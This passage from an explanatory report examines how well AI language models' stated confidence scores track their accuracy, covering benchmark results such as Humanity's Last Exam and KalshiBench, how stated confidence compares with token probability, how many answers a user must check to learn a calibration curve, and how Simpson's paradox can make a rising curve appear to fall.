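The test's design may make the good models look better calibrated than they are. Nearly all of them could do the calculations, and it's fairly obvious that nobody can work out the color of a kiosk. So a model can give high and low confidence scores in sensible places just by recognizing the type of question, which is easier than telling right answers from wrong ones within a single type. The points on each curve also come from only 200 different questions, so small departures from the diagonal mean little.

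### Two clusters that carry information

A model's stated confidence can fall into two clusters without its calibration curve being flat. Cacioli retrained Gemma 3 4B to state confidence that matched how consistently it answered correctly. The model first answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli then set a target confidence for each question, from 5% if none of the ten answers was right to 95% if all of them were. For 85% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, so most of the targets were 5% or 95%.

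On about 1,000 new questions, the retrained model gave a confidence of 5% for half of its answers and 95% for nearly all the others. It was right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so it was underconfident at 5% and overconfident at 95%. But the curve between the two points is steep, and the AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774.

This success came from a second attempt that Cacioli hadn't originally planned. The first attempt left out every question for which the model's most common answer was wrong. That removed almost all the examples of low confidence, and the model still stated near-maximum confidence 98% of the time. The second attempt also lowered the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%.

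### Hard questions and easy questions

A model's calibration curve can differ between hard and easy questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Overall, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 59% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, every model except the smallest was underconfident.

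These sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test in which only the difficulty changes. Given a person's sex and minimum age, the model predicts their age at death and states how likely that prediction is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the true probability. For predictions within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, while the true probability was 10%. For predictions within 20 years, stated confidence averaged 81%, while the true probability was 92%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

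The five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did much better than the six chat models. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly overconfidence grew with difficulty. As predictions get harder, confidence falls about as fast as accuracy in a model with a value near 0, and hardly falls at all in a model with a value near 1. DeepSeek-R1 had a value of 0.05 and Claude Haiku 3 had 0.996.

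People show the same pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It can arise without general overconfidence, because confidence that follows accuracy only loosely will be too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high. A user who learns to discount a model's confidence scores on hard questions would therefore be wrong to discount them on easy ones, where they may need raising.

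### Humanity's Last Exam

The most visible calibration figures for new models come from a difficult test, Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues designed it after leading models had passed 90% on older tests such as MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). Each model states a confidence with each answer. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports a calibration error for most of the models. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

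When *Humanity's Last Exam* first came out, models typically got less than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) reports that two new reasoning models had much lower errors than their predecessors. In an August 2025 copy of Scale AI's leaderboard for the test, the top entry had an accuracy of 25% and a calibration error of 50. After an update in September 2026, the top entry had an accuracy of 55% and an error of 39.

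That fall in error, from 50 in 2025 to 39 in 2026, may come entirely from the top entry getting more questions right, rather than from more cautious scores. If the top entry had always stated 100%, its error would have been about 75 in 2025 and 45 in 2026. Its actual error was closer to this figure in 2026 than in 2025.

Equally accurate models can differ widely in calibration. The second and third entries on the 2026 leaderboard both answer about 46.5% of the questions correctly, but one has a calibration error of 20 and the other has 51. An error of 51 is nearly what the model would get by always stating 100% confidence. The fourth entry, Sonnet 5.5, has almost the same accuracy but no calibration error listed.

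An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists the leaderboard's calibration errors as of February 2026: 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 46 for Claude Opus 4.6, 49 for GPT-5 Pro and 67 for Kimi K2.5. The first two have the best Brier scores on *Confidence Bench*, where Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069, or about 7 points. The two tests' error measures aren't identical, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. Opus 4.6's calibration curve is near the diagonal on *Confidence Bench* and far below it on Humanity's Last Exam.

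Part of the apparent overconfidence comes from how the exam's questions were selected. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models failed it. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers a confidence score of 90 and only the ten questions it got wrong are kept, its accuracy at that score falls from 90% to zero, though the model is the same. The filter used older models, so it affects newer ones less, but in the same direction. Errors in the answer key also add to the apparent overconfidence. In 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Scale Labs now also has a continually corrected version of the exam.

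### Why do the numbers crowd together?

Imitation explains the roundness well. In the life-expectancy test, 91% of the scores from chat models were multiples of five, and several models gave only multiples of five. Michael and colleagues also looked at token probabilities for three of the models, and fewer than 1% of those were multiples of five, so the rounding happens when the model writes a number. Reasoning models rounded less, averaging 61%, with a range from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.

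Imitation may also partly explain why scores crowd near the top of the scale. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 30 open-weight models on a scale from 0 to 10. Smaller base models, which have had no post-training, often gave scores concentrated around 8 or 10. Post-training made calibration worse, with the average ECE of stated confidence rising from 0.191 in the base models to 0.287 in the post-trained ones.

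Kumaran proposes that a model's stated confidence reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer, more than how likely the answer is to be right. In the experiment, each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, the model saw its answer again and chose either to submit it to a user or to replace it with "I don't know". If stated confidence measures correctness, it should predict which answers are right about as well as it predicts which ones the model will submit.

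The models' stated confidence predicted whether they would submit an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. For four models without reasoning, each tested on two sets of questions, the AUROC was typically 0.13 higher for submitting than for correctness when the models chose from ten labels, and 0.20 higher when they wrote a number. For token probability, the typical difference was only 0.02. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in 15 of 16 tests.

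This difference could arise even if the scores are genuine estimates of correctness. Suppose a model submits every answer it scores above 70 and withholds the rest. Its scores then predict its choices perfectly, but they predict correctness less well because some answers scored 80 will still be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted which answers the model would submit, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

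That test assumes that token probability captures most of the information available to the model. The assumption is reasonable for the models without reasoning, for which token probability was the best predictor of correctness. Measurements inside Gemma 4 31B also support Kumaran's account. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would later withhold its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, using the model's internal activity just after it had answered and before any mention of withholding answers. A similar classifier predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

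Readiness to submit explains poor discrimination better than it explains crowding. The models in these tests withheld from 6% to 83% of their answers. If readiness to submit fully explained crowding, the models that often withheld answers would also have often stated low confidence.

The wording of the request also affects the confidence that models state. Zhang and colleagues found that putting approval or criticism before a question could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the token probabilities. Example scores in the prompt also changed the spread of the models' scores. The prompt in *Confidence Bench* gives 25 as the score for a random guess, and Flash-Lite's lower cluster is near that number. The cluster might well be somewhere else if the prompt didn't mention 25.

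Sometimes rewording the instructions stops a model from giving a score. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, one paraphrase left Mistral 7B stating a readable number for only 0.2% of film reviews. But asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed the overconfidence on MMLU-Pro by less than 10 points for four of the five models, which remained heavily overconfident either way.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked models to rate their confidence in answers without telling them the source. The scores hardly distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and models gave higher scores to their own wrong answers than to other models' wrong answers. Writing the same correct answer in a different accepted form also changed its score. A model's score can therefore depend on how familiar the wording is to the model, as well as on whether the answer is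 true.

### Is token probability any better?

Across the tasks and models that Zhang and colleagues tested, stated confidence was only weakly correlated with token probability. The correlation across questions averaged 0.135.

The case for stated confidence goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from the model's output. The models it tested had been trained with RLHF, which can distort token probabilities. Another argument is that token probability measures how expected the words are, while a direct question is at least about the claim. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false statement in which every word fits naturally after the ones before it.

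Xiong and colleagues nevertheless found that methods using the model's internal probabilities were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522. Later results are mixed, as the table shows. In Cacioli's test, the token measure is how concentrated the model's probabilities were at the first word of the answer.

| Test | ECE, stated | ECE, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
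|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merdjanovska and colleagues: Qwen3-32B, four classification tasks | 0.235 | 0.283 | 0.661 | 0.623 |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee: five small models, MMLU-Pro | 0.61–0.78 | 0.09–0.50 | – | – |
| Kumaran: four models without reasoning | – | – | 0.51–0.68 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Cacioli: Gemma 3 4B, trivia | – | – | 0.554 | 0.701 |
| Kim and Kang: five models, token probability after the plain question | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.702 | 0.568 |
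| Kim and Kang: the same answers, token probability after the original prompt | 0.433 | 0.308 | 0.702 | 0.757 |

Whether token probability or written confidence is better calibrated depends largely on how hard the questions are. On MMLU-Pro, the models Karmakar and Chatterjee tested spread their token probabilities over several options but still wrote high confidence numbers, so token probability was far better calibrated. On four easier tasks, neither measure was consistently better. This makes sense, because a model that nearly always writes 95% can't be far off on a task where it gets most answers right.

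How well token probability separates correct answers from incorrect ones depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only this text when they measured the answer's token probability. After the plain question, token probability separated correct from incorrect answers less well than stated confidence did. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it did better than stated confidence on average, and better than it had after the plain question in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Most of this improvement came from the prompt's instruction to give a short answer, and little came from its request for a confidence score.

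The token probabilities had almost the same average ECE after both prompts, but their calibration curves were on opposite sides of the diagonal. After the plain question, the token probability averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. Two studies of the same model could therefore report similar calibration errors even though users would have to adjust the token probabilities up in one study and down in the other.

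Stated confidence and token probability are even harder to compare in reasoning models. The answer often appears in such a model's reasoning before the model writes its final answer, so the final answer's token probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. In the seven tests where Kumaran could compare the two measures in reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in four. Michael and colleagues had the same difficulty with models they told to reason step by step. They found stated confidence about as well calibrated as token probability, and often slightly better.

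## How many answers must a user check before the curve shows?

A user has to check about 20 answers at each of two scores to see a 40-point difference in accuracy, but about 290 at each to see a 10-point difference. When scores crowd together, the differences in accuracy are usually small because the user sees only a short piece of the curve. This problem is separate from the curve's shape. Even with a straight, rising curve, which is the easiest kind to learn, the user may need months to notice that it rises.

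Users see less of a calibration curve when a system's scores are close together. For example, one system might give scores of 50 and 90 and be right 40% and 80% of the time, while another gives scores of 85 and 95 and is right 70% and 80% of the time. In both systems, accuracy rises by one point for each point of score, but the first system's scores span 40 points of its curve and the second's span only 10. Many language models resemble the second system. Merdjanovska and colleagues found one that gave more than half its answers a score of 95.

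### The arithmetic

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a 2026 methodology guide, gives a standard formula for comparing two proportions, such as the pass rates of two kinds of exam:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here n is the number of checked answers at each score, and p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies at the two scores. The z values depend on how sure the user wants to be. The figures in this section assume a two-sided 5% test, so a user comparing two equally accurate scores would wrongly conclude 5% of the time that they differ. They also assume 80% power, so the user would detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. *Statistical primer* lists the z values for these choices as 1.960 and 0.842, which makes the squared term 7.85. The formula also assumes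 that answers are right or wrong independently of one another and that accuracy at each score stays constant.

For accuracies of 70% and 80%, n is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290. For 40% and 80%, it is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.16, or about 20. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of checks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The formula is less accurate for small samples, and a common correction raises the second result from about 20 to about 24.

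The second system's user has to wait even longer if one of the scores is rare. If only a fifth of the answers score 85, the user will have received about 1,450 answers by the time 290 of them have that score, though they need to check only 290 of the others. A user who checks every answer can stop sooner, because the extra checks at 95 partly make up for having fewer at 85. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, a hospital study, uses a version of the formula for groups of unequal size. With a two-sided 5% test, that version gives a total of about 980 answers, 196 of them scored 85.

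A user needs far fewer checks to learn how often the system is right overall than to see the curve. Estimating an accuracy of p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² checks. For an accuracy near 80% and a margin of 10 points, that is about 60.

The table shows how long each task would take someone who gets five scored answers a day and can check them all.

| What the user wants to learn | Answers needed | Time |
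|---|---|---|
| Whether 90 is better than 50 (80% against 40%) | 40 | 8 days |
| Overall accuracy, to within 10 points | 60 | 12 days |
| Whether 95 is better than 85 (80% against 70%), both equally common | 580 | 4 months |
| The same, if a fifth score 85 and the user checks everything | 980 | 6½ months |
| The same, if the user waits for 290 answers at 85 | 1,450 | 9½ months |

By the time the user has finished one of the longer tasks, the developer may have replaced the model.

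These are a researcher's standards, and a user who only wants to pick the more accurate of two scores needs fewer checks. If the accuracies are 70% and 80%, about 60 checks at each score are enough to pick the better one nine times out of ten. With only 20 at each, the answers scored 85 will do at least as well as those scored 95 about 29% of the time. A user who finds no clear difference after 20 checks at each score shouldn't conclude that the curve is flat, because a test that small would detect a 10-point difference only about 11% of the time.

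### How people handle weak cues

Crowding the scores together lowers cue validity even when the curve stays the same. If each system's two scores are equally common, the first system's scores have a validity of 0.41 and the second's have a validity of 0.12. The weakest useful cue in Naylor and Clark's experiment had a validity of 0.20.

Uhl (1966) gave people 360 trials with three cues that together accounted for all, two thirds, a third or none of the variation in the outcome. As that share fell, performance fell in proportion, according to the abstract in Holzworth's bibliography. The second system's scores account for just over 1% of the variation in whether its answers are right.

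Studies differ on whether people overreact to weak cues or neglect them. Brehmer and Lindberg (1970) tested 54 undergraduates with cue validities of 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90, and found that their predictions were more extreme at the lower validities. Björkman (1969) found the opposite in a task with two possible cues and two possible outcomes, where 50 students tended to rely too much on a high-validity cue and too little on a low-validity one. Björkman's task is closer to judging whether an answer is right or wrong, so users may be more likely to neglect a weak score than to overreact to it.

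People also don't seem to gather more evidence when they need it. In Brehmer's (1979) experiments, 18 high school students tested hypotheses about how a cue related to an outcome, and used the same amount of information whatever the cue's validity. Kuylenstierna and Brehmer (1981) gave 32 high school students memory aids and told them the task was statistical. This helped somewhat, but the students still tried complicated rules to explain random variation when a straight line would have worked best. The researchers attributed this to a belief in the "law of small numbers", the expectation that a small sample will closely resemble the whole. A user who made the same mistake could check a dozen answers at each score and see a peak in the curve that was only chance.

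Users may also misjudge scores they rarely see. Bauer (1972) had 144 undergraduates learn about two cues, one more frequent than the other. The students underestimated the validity of the rarer cue and overestimated that of the common one. When they bet on an outcome, they generally preferred the common cue, regardless of which was more valid.

One possible explanation, which Estes (1976) suggested based on experiments with 116 people, is that people remember how often events occur and base their predictions on those frequencies. This can mislead them when some cues are more common than others. Suppose the second system gives 80 answers a score of 95 and 20 answers a score of 85. It will make about 16 mistakes at 95 and 6 at 85. Someone who remembers the number of mistakes, without allowing for the number of answers, could decide that 95 is the riskier score.

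### When a low score finally appears

A user who has checked only high-scoring answers has no direct evidence of how accurate low-scoring ones are. Suppose a user has checked hundreds of answers scored 95, found that about 80% were right, and then gets an answer scored 50. If the system's accuracy is always 15 points below its score, the chance that this answer is right is 35%. If the system is an overconfident classifier with a temperature of 2, the chance is 50%, and if its curve is flat, the chance is 80%. All three curves pass through nearly the same point at 95, so more checks at that score would do little to tell them apart.

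Checking answers at two nearby scores helps only a little. After checking 290 answers at a score of 85 and 290 at 95, a user could draw a straight line through the two accuracies and extend it down to 50. The line would predict an accuracy of 35%, but even assuming the curve is straight, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 64%. Busemeyer and colleagues report that people tend to extrapolate in the right direction, but the user also needs to know how far accuracy drops.

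People may not notice when they are judging values outside the range they learned from. Brehmer (1978) trained undergraduates on one part of a cue's range and tested them on the other, and their predictions were no less consistent there. A user might judge low scores by a steady rule without realizing that they have never checked it on low scores.

### Ignoring the score

A simpler alternative is to learn how often the system is right overall and assume that every answer has that chance of being right. This takes about 60 checks, and it works as well as learning the curve if the curve is flat.

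Assuming the overall accuracy for every answer also does little harm if the scores fall in a narrow band. Suppose four fifths of the second system's answers score 95, where it is 80% accurate, and the rest score 85, where it is 70% accurate. Its overall accuracy is 78%, so a user who assumes 78% for every answer is wrong by 2 points at 95 and 8 points at 85. This affects what the user does only if they need an accuracy between 70% and 80%. Someone who requires 75%, for example, would accept the answers scored 85 when they should check them.

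The loss is much larger when the scores form two clusters with very different accuracies. If the first system gives its two scores equally often, it is right 60% of the time, so a user who ignores the scores and accepts every answer makes the right decision on 60 answers in 100. A user who accepts the answers scored 90 and rejects those scored 50 makes the right decision on 70.

The small model that Cacioli retrained is a more extreme case. It was right 22% of the time at a score of 5 and 77% of the time at 95. Knowing its overall accuracy, about 50%, barely helps a user decide which answers to accept, but following the scores would give the right decision about 77 times in 100. About a dozen checks at each score would be enough to see the difference. However, having scores in two clusters doesn't help if the curve is almost flat, as it was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

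A sensible first step is therefore to check about 20 low-scoring and 20 high-scoring answers. If accuracy differs greatly between the two groups, the user should rely on the scores. Otherwise, the user can ignore the scores unless a small difference matters. The same 40 checks, weighted by how common each group is, already give a rough estimate of overall accuracy.

Users may find it hard to ignore a useless score. Castellan and Edgell (1973) found that people given two cues used both, even when one had no validity. Edgell and Hennessey (1980) gave 84 undergraduates one or three irrelevant cues while one outcome occurred on either 70% or 90% of trials. With three irrelevant cues instead of one, the students made less use of the 70% rate, but their use of the 90% rate hardly changed. Useless scores might therefore distract users most when a system is only moderately accurate.

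People also abandon simple rules that work. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave undergraduates a rule that was right 70% of the time. Students did best when the researchers warned them against abandoning it or offered no money for good performance. The others changed strategies more often after mistakes. A user who knows that a system is right 80% of the time may still be tempted to look for an explanation of its mistakes in the scores.

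### Checking only some answers

All these calculations assume that the user checks a fair sample of the answers at each score. But people may check mainly the answers they doubt, which can make a rising curve appear to fall.

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time at a score of 90 and 60% of the time at a score of 60. The user trusts high scores, so out of 100 answers scored 90, they check only the ten that look plainly wrong, and three turn out to be right. They are more suspicious of answers scored 60, so they check 80 out of 100, and 44 turn out to be right. In the user's experience, the system is right 30% of the time at 90 and 55% of the time at 60. Checking more answers in the same way would make the user more confident in the wrong conclusion that the system is less accurate at 90 than at 60.

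Other users may check nothing and learn about mistakes only when they cause trouble. If half of the mistakes go unnoticed, accuracies of 70% and 80% look like 85% and 90%. The system seems more reliable than it is, and the difference in accuracy between the two scores appears to be 5 points instead of 10. The user would then need about 680 answers at each score to detect the difference, instead of 290.

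A user who throws away low-scoring answers without checking them never finds out how many were right. With Cacioli's model, for example, they would discard every answer scored 5 and not learn that about a fifth were correct.

Experiments that let people choose their own evidence have had mixed results. In Kamouri (1987), people learned how a manager's actions (the cues) affected the number of customer orders. Those who saw cases in a fixed sequence learned best, those who looked up cases by the manager's actions did worse, and those who looked them up by the number of orders did worst. Looking up cases by outcome resembles studying only a system's known mistakes. But in an experiment with 32 undergraduates, Lindberg and Brehmer (1977) found that people chose better rules when they could select the cue values themselves. Neither experiment let people choose cases because they doubted a particular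 answer, and choosing that way creates the false curve in the example.

Users who stop checking answers may also start to use the scores differently. When Brehmer and Lindberg (1971) stopped giving feedback to 96 high school students, the students' predictions began to rise more steeply with the cue. But Hendrix and Dudycha (1981) found that withdrawing feedback generally had little effect on the 150 people they tested.

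Users can avoid the false curve by deciding which answers to check before reading them. For example, they could check every answer scored 85 and every fourth answer scored 95. Choosing by score doesn't distort the curve, because the answers checked at each score are a fair sample of all answers with that score.

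## Do real AI curves ever slope downward or turn back?

Some AI curves do slope downward or turn back, but most of the reported cases come from a few answers, a misread score or a mixture of different tasks. Curves usually rise. Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relation between stated confidence and accuracy when they combined results from the models they tested. When that relation fails, it more often disappears than reverses. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) analyzed 685,000 long answers from up to 20 models, mostly to science and mathematics questions, and found no correlation between the instruction-tuned models' stated confidence and their accuracy. The curve that ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also almost flat.

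A reported dip is convincing if it is based on enough answers, is larger than chance would produce, and appears again in other data. The clearest case that meets these criteria comes from AI systems that read brain scans, where the direction of the curve depends on who is being scanned.

### Small samples and slight slopes

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 finance and insurance questions, three times each. The models searched for the answers in a folder that held either only the relevant documents or many others as well. The table shows how many of Claude Fable 5's answers were right in each range of stated confidence.

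| Score | Relevant documents only | Full folder |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 6 |
| 60–79 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 80–89 | 13 of 20 | 17 of 26 |
| 90–100 | 92 of 97 | 72 of 81 |

In both columns, accuracy seems to fall from the 60–79 range to the 80–89 range, but the lower range has only five answers in each. If their true accuracy were also 65%, all five would be right about 12% of the time, and at least four would be right about 43% of the time. The second column only weakly confirms the first because it uses the same questions. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of how they were written, and one such error would change the measured accuracy of a group of five by 20 percentage points.

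*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) has many more model responses but only three texts. Six models had to match three short handwritten texts to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45 years old. Stated confidence correlated negatively with correctness for GPT-4o (−0.27), Grok 4.5 (−0.21) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14). The correlation was slightly positive for Claude Fable 5 (0.12) and close to zero for the other two models.

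Each session produced three linked answers, because a model that gives one text the wrong label must get at least one other wrong. If each session counts as a single observation, Gemini's correlation could easily be chance, but the other two would still be unlikely to arise by chance. More sessions can't make up for having only three texts. Lee chose them because their style is misleading. The 17-year-old wrote formally, and the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. A model that is surest about a text it usually gets wrong will show a negative correlation however often it repeats the task.

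A slight reversal also appears in a much larger sample. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the language model that Apple builds into its devices on about 2,900 trivia and exam questions. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.471 (95% confidence interval 0.456 to 0.485), so its wrong answers tended to get slightly higher scores than its right ones. The reversal didn't recur when the model answered in free text instead of a fixed format, where the AUROC was 0.529 on trivia and 0.519 on school mathematics. Users would hardly notice the reversal, because the model's average score was 98.8.

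The relation between confidence and accuracy may also depend on what happened earlier in a conversation. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether they had perceived or imagined an item and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. After a delay, accuracy no longer predicted confidence, and giving the models feedback reversed the relation.

Not all reports of "non-monotonic" calibration are about the shape of the curve. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) gave 47 trick questions to Llama 3.1 8B with four amounts of reasoning. As the amount increased, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) went from 0.044 to 0.104, then to 0.050 and 0.015. Calibration error therefore rose and fell with the amount of reasoning, but accuracy could still rise with the confidence score at each amount. The figures are also inconsistent. Without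 reasoning, the model's average confidence was 49 points above its accuracy, so its ECE should have been at least 0.49.

### KalshiBench and the meaning of a score

A falling curve can also come from comparing scores with the wrong thing. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes/no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The table gives the published results for GPT-5.2. The last column is the reported accuracy times the number of answers.

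| Score | Answers | Reported accuracy | Implied number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 50–60 | 42 | 42.9% | 18 |
| 60–70 | 50 | 48.0% | 24 |
| 70–80 | 41 | 48.8% | 20 |
| 80–90 | 62 | 38.7% | 24 |
| 90–100 | 104 | 33.7% | 35 |
| All | 300 | – | 121 |

This looks like a curve that rises and then turns back, and the groups are fairly large. The difference between answers scored above and below 80 is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. But Nel also reports that only 28% of GPT-5.2's answers scored above 90 were wrong, which would make 72% right instead of 34%.

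The column labeled accuracy must count how often the outcome was "yes", which explains the contradiction. For GPT-5.2, the total is 121 out of 300, or 40%, which is exactly the number of questions that resolved "yes". The model answered 196 questions correctly, or 65%. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 also gives 121, although that model got 208 questions right.

The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", so counting "yes" outcomes would be correct if the model had followed it. The model would then have given a score below 50 whenever it answered "no". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave only one score below 50, so it seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer. When it was 95% sure of "no" and was right, the result was plotted as a failure at a score of 95 in the published curve.

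The same comparison is possible for all five models.

| Model | "No" answers | Scores below 50 | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 |
| Kimi K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 |

Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction almost every time, and the three models in the middle only some of the time. The reported ECE is lowest for the model that followed it most often and highest for the one that followed it least often, so these figures partly measure how each model understood the question.

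GPT-5.2 was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 65%. Its ECE must therefore be at least 0.15, and would be about 0.15 if it was overconfident at every confidence level. That is much lower than the 0.395 on which Nel based the conclusion that extended reasoning made calibration worse. Nel's error rates also show no sign of a downturn. GPT-5.2 was right 65% of the time overall, 70% at scores above 70, and 72% both above 80 and above 90.

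Users can make the same mistake with any system that gives the probability of "yes", such as the hallucination detectors in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026). Someone who sees only "10%" might think the system is very unsure, when it is confident that the answer is "no".

Suppose such a system is perfectly calibrated and chooses "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" is above 50%. It's right 90% of the time when it displays 10, 70% at 30, 70% at 70 and 90% at 90. A user who reads the number as confidence in the system's answer would see accuracy fall and then rise. That relation is one of the harder ones to learn, and a clearer label would have given the user a straight, rising line instead.

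### How mixing reverses a curve

Rising curves can combine into a falling one, even when the user reads every score correctly. Suppose an AI system does two kinds of task, and a score of 95 is more reliable than a score of 85 in both.

| | Right at 85 | Right at 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier task | 80% | 90% |
| Harder task | 40% | 50% |
| What the user sees | 72% | 58% |

The last row assumes that four fifths of the answers scored 85 come from the easier task and four fifths of those scored 95 come from the harder one. At 85, the user sees 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72% right. At 95, they see 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

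The misleading fall can take fewer checks to detect than the real rises. With the standards used earlier (a 5% test with 80% power), a user would need about 180 checks at each score to detect the fall from 72% to 58%. Detecting the rise within a single task would take about 200 checks at each score for the easier task and 385 for the harder one. A careful user who didn't separate the tasks could therefore become convinced that answers with high scores are less often right.

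Some real AI curves do slope downward or turn back. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) showed eight models 3,888 images from brain scans and asked whether each image contained a tumor or other gross abnormality. About a third of the images came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and the rest from healthy volunteers.

One of the models, Gemma 4 12B, gave an average confidence score of 97 when it answered "yes" and 90.5 when it answered "no", whether the answer was right or wrong. The table shows how often each answer was right. The last two rows are calculated from the model's accuracy on images with and without abnormalities.

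| Images | "Yes" (average score 97) | "No" (average score 90.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Glioma patients | 83% | 44% |
| Healthy volunteers | 0% | 100% |
| Both groups together | 27% | 84% |
| Patients, if only 10% of images were abnormal | 19% | 94% |

The higher-scoring answer was more reliable for the patients, but the relation reversed for the healthy volunteers because every "yes" was wrong for them. Confidence and correctness were also negatively correlated in the combined data (−0.46). The correlation had opposite signs in the two groups for all eight models, though it was close to zero for two of them.

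Sabbaghziarani and colleagues explain this by splitting the covariance between the score c and correctness z, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Cov}(c,z) = q(1-q)(\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}})(A_{\text{yes}}-A_{\text{no}}) + q\,\text{Cov}(c,z \mid \text{yes}) + (1-q)\,\text{Cov}(c,z \mid \text{no})$$

Here q is the share of "yes" answers, μ is the average score for each answer, and A is how often each answer is right. The first term captures differences between "yes" and "no". The other two capture whether right answers score higher than wrong ones when the model gives the same answer. For Gemma, the last two terms were small in the combined data, so the direction of the relation depended mainly on which answer was right more often.

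The curve's direction depends on how common abnormalities are. Of the patients' images, 70% were abnormal. If fewer than about half had been, Gemma's "no" answers would have been more reliable than its "yes" answers, and the direction would have reversed without any change in its ability to recognize either kind of image. The curve could therefore rise in a specialist clinic but fall in a screening program.

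The two groups also differed in their scanners and in how the images were prepared, and no expert checked the volunteers' images for abnormalities. But the calculation for a 10% share uses only the patients' images, so those differences can't explain its result. The same reversal would occur with any detector that reports higher confidence in its positive results than in its negative ones, if people use it where real cases are rare.

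A doctor could avoid the problem by judging the "yes" and "no" answers separately. The doctor would then have two accuracies to learn, and the score would add little. The score was still of some use among the patients. One cutoff kept 24% of the images with an error rate of no more than 10%, compared with 17% among all the "yes" answers.

A curve could also mislead if it pools answers to prompts with different amounts of material. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two models judge how far off forecasts of a household's electricity use were. With the most supporting information, including a written explanation, the models' average confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy went from 36% to 39%, a difference that could be chance. If people supply more documents with harder questions, the hardest questions could end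 up with the highest confidence scores.

A developer's calibration curve can't rule out such effects, because calibration depends on both the score and the set of questions (*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Switching and updating models

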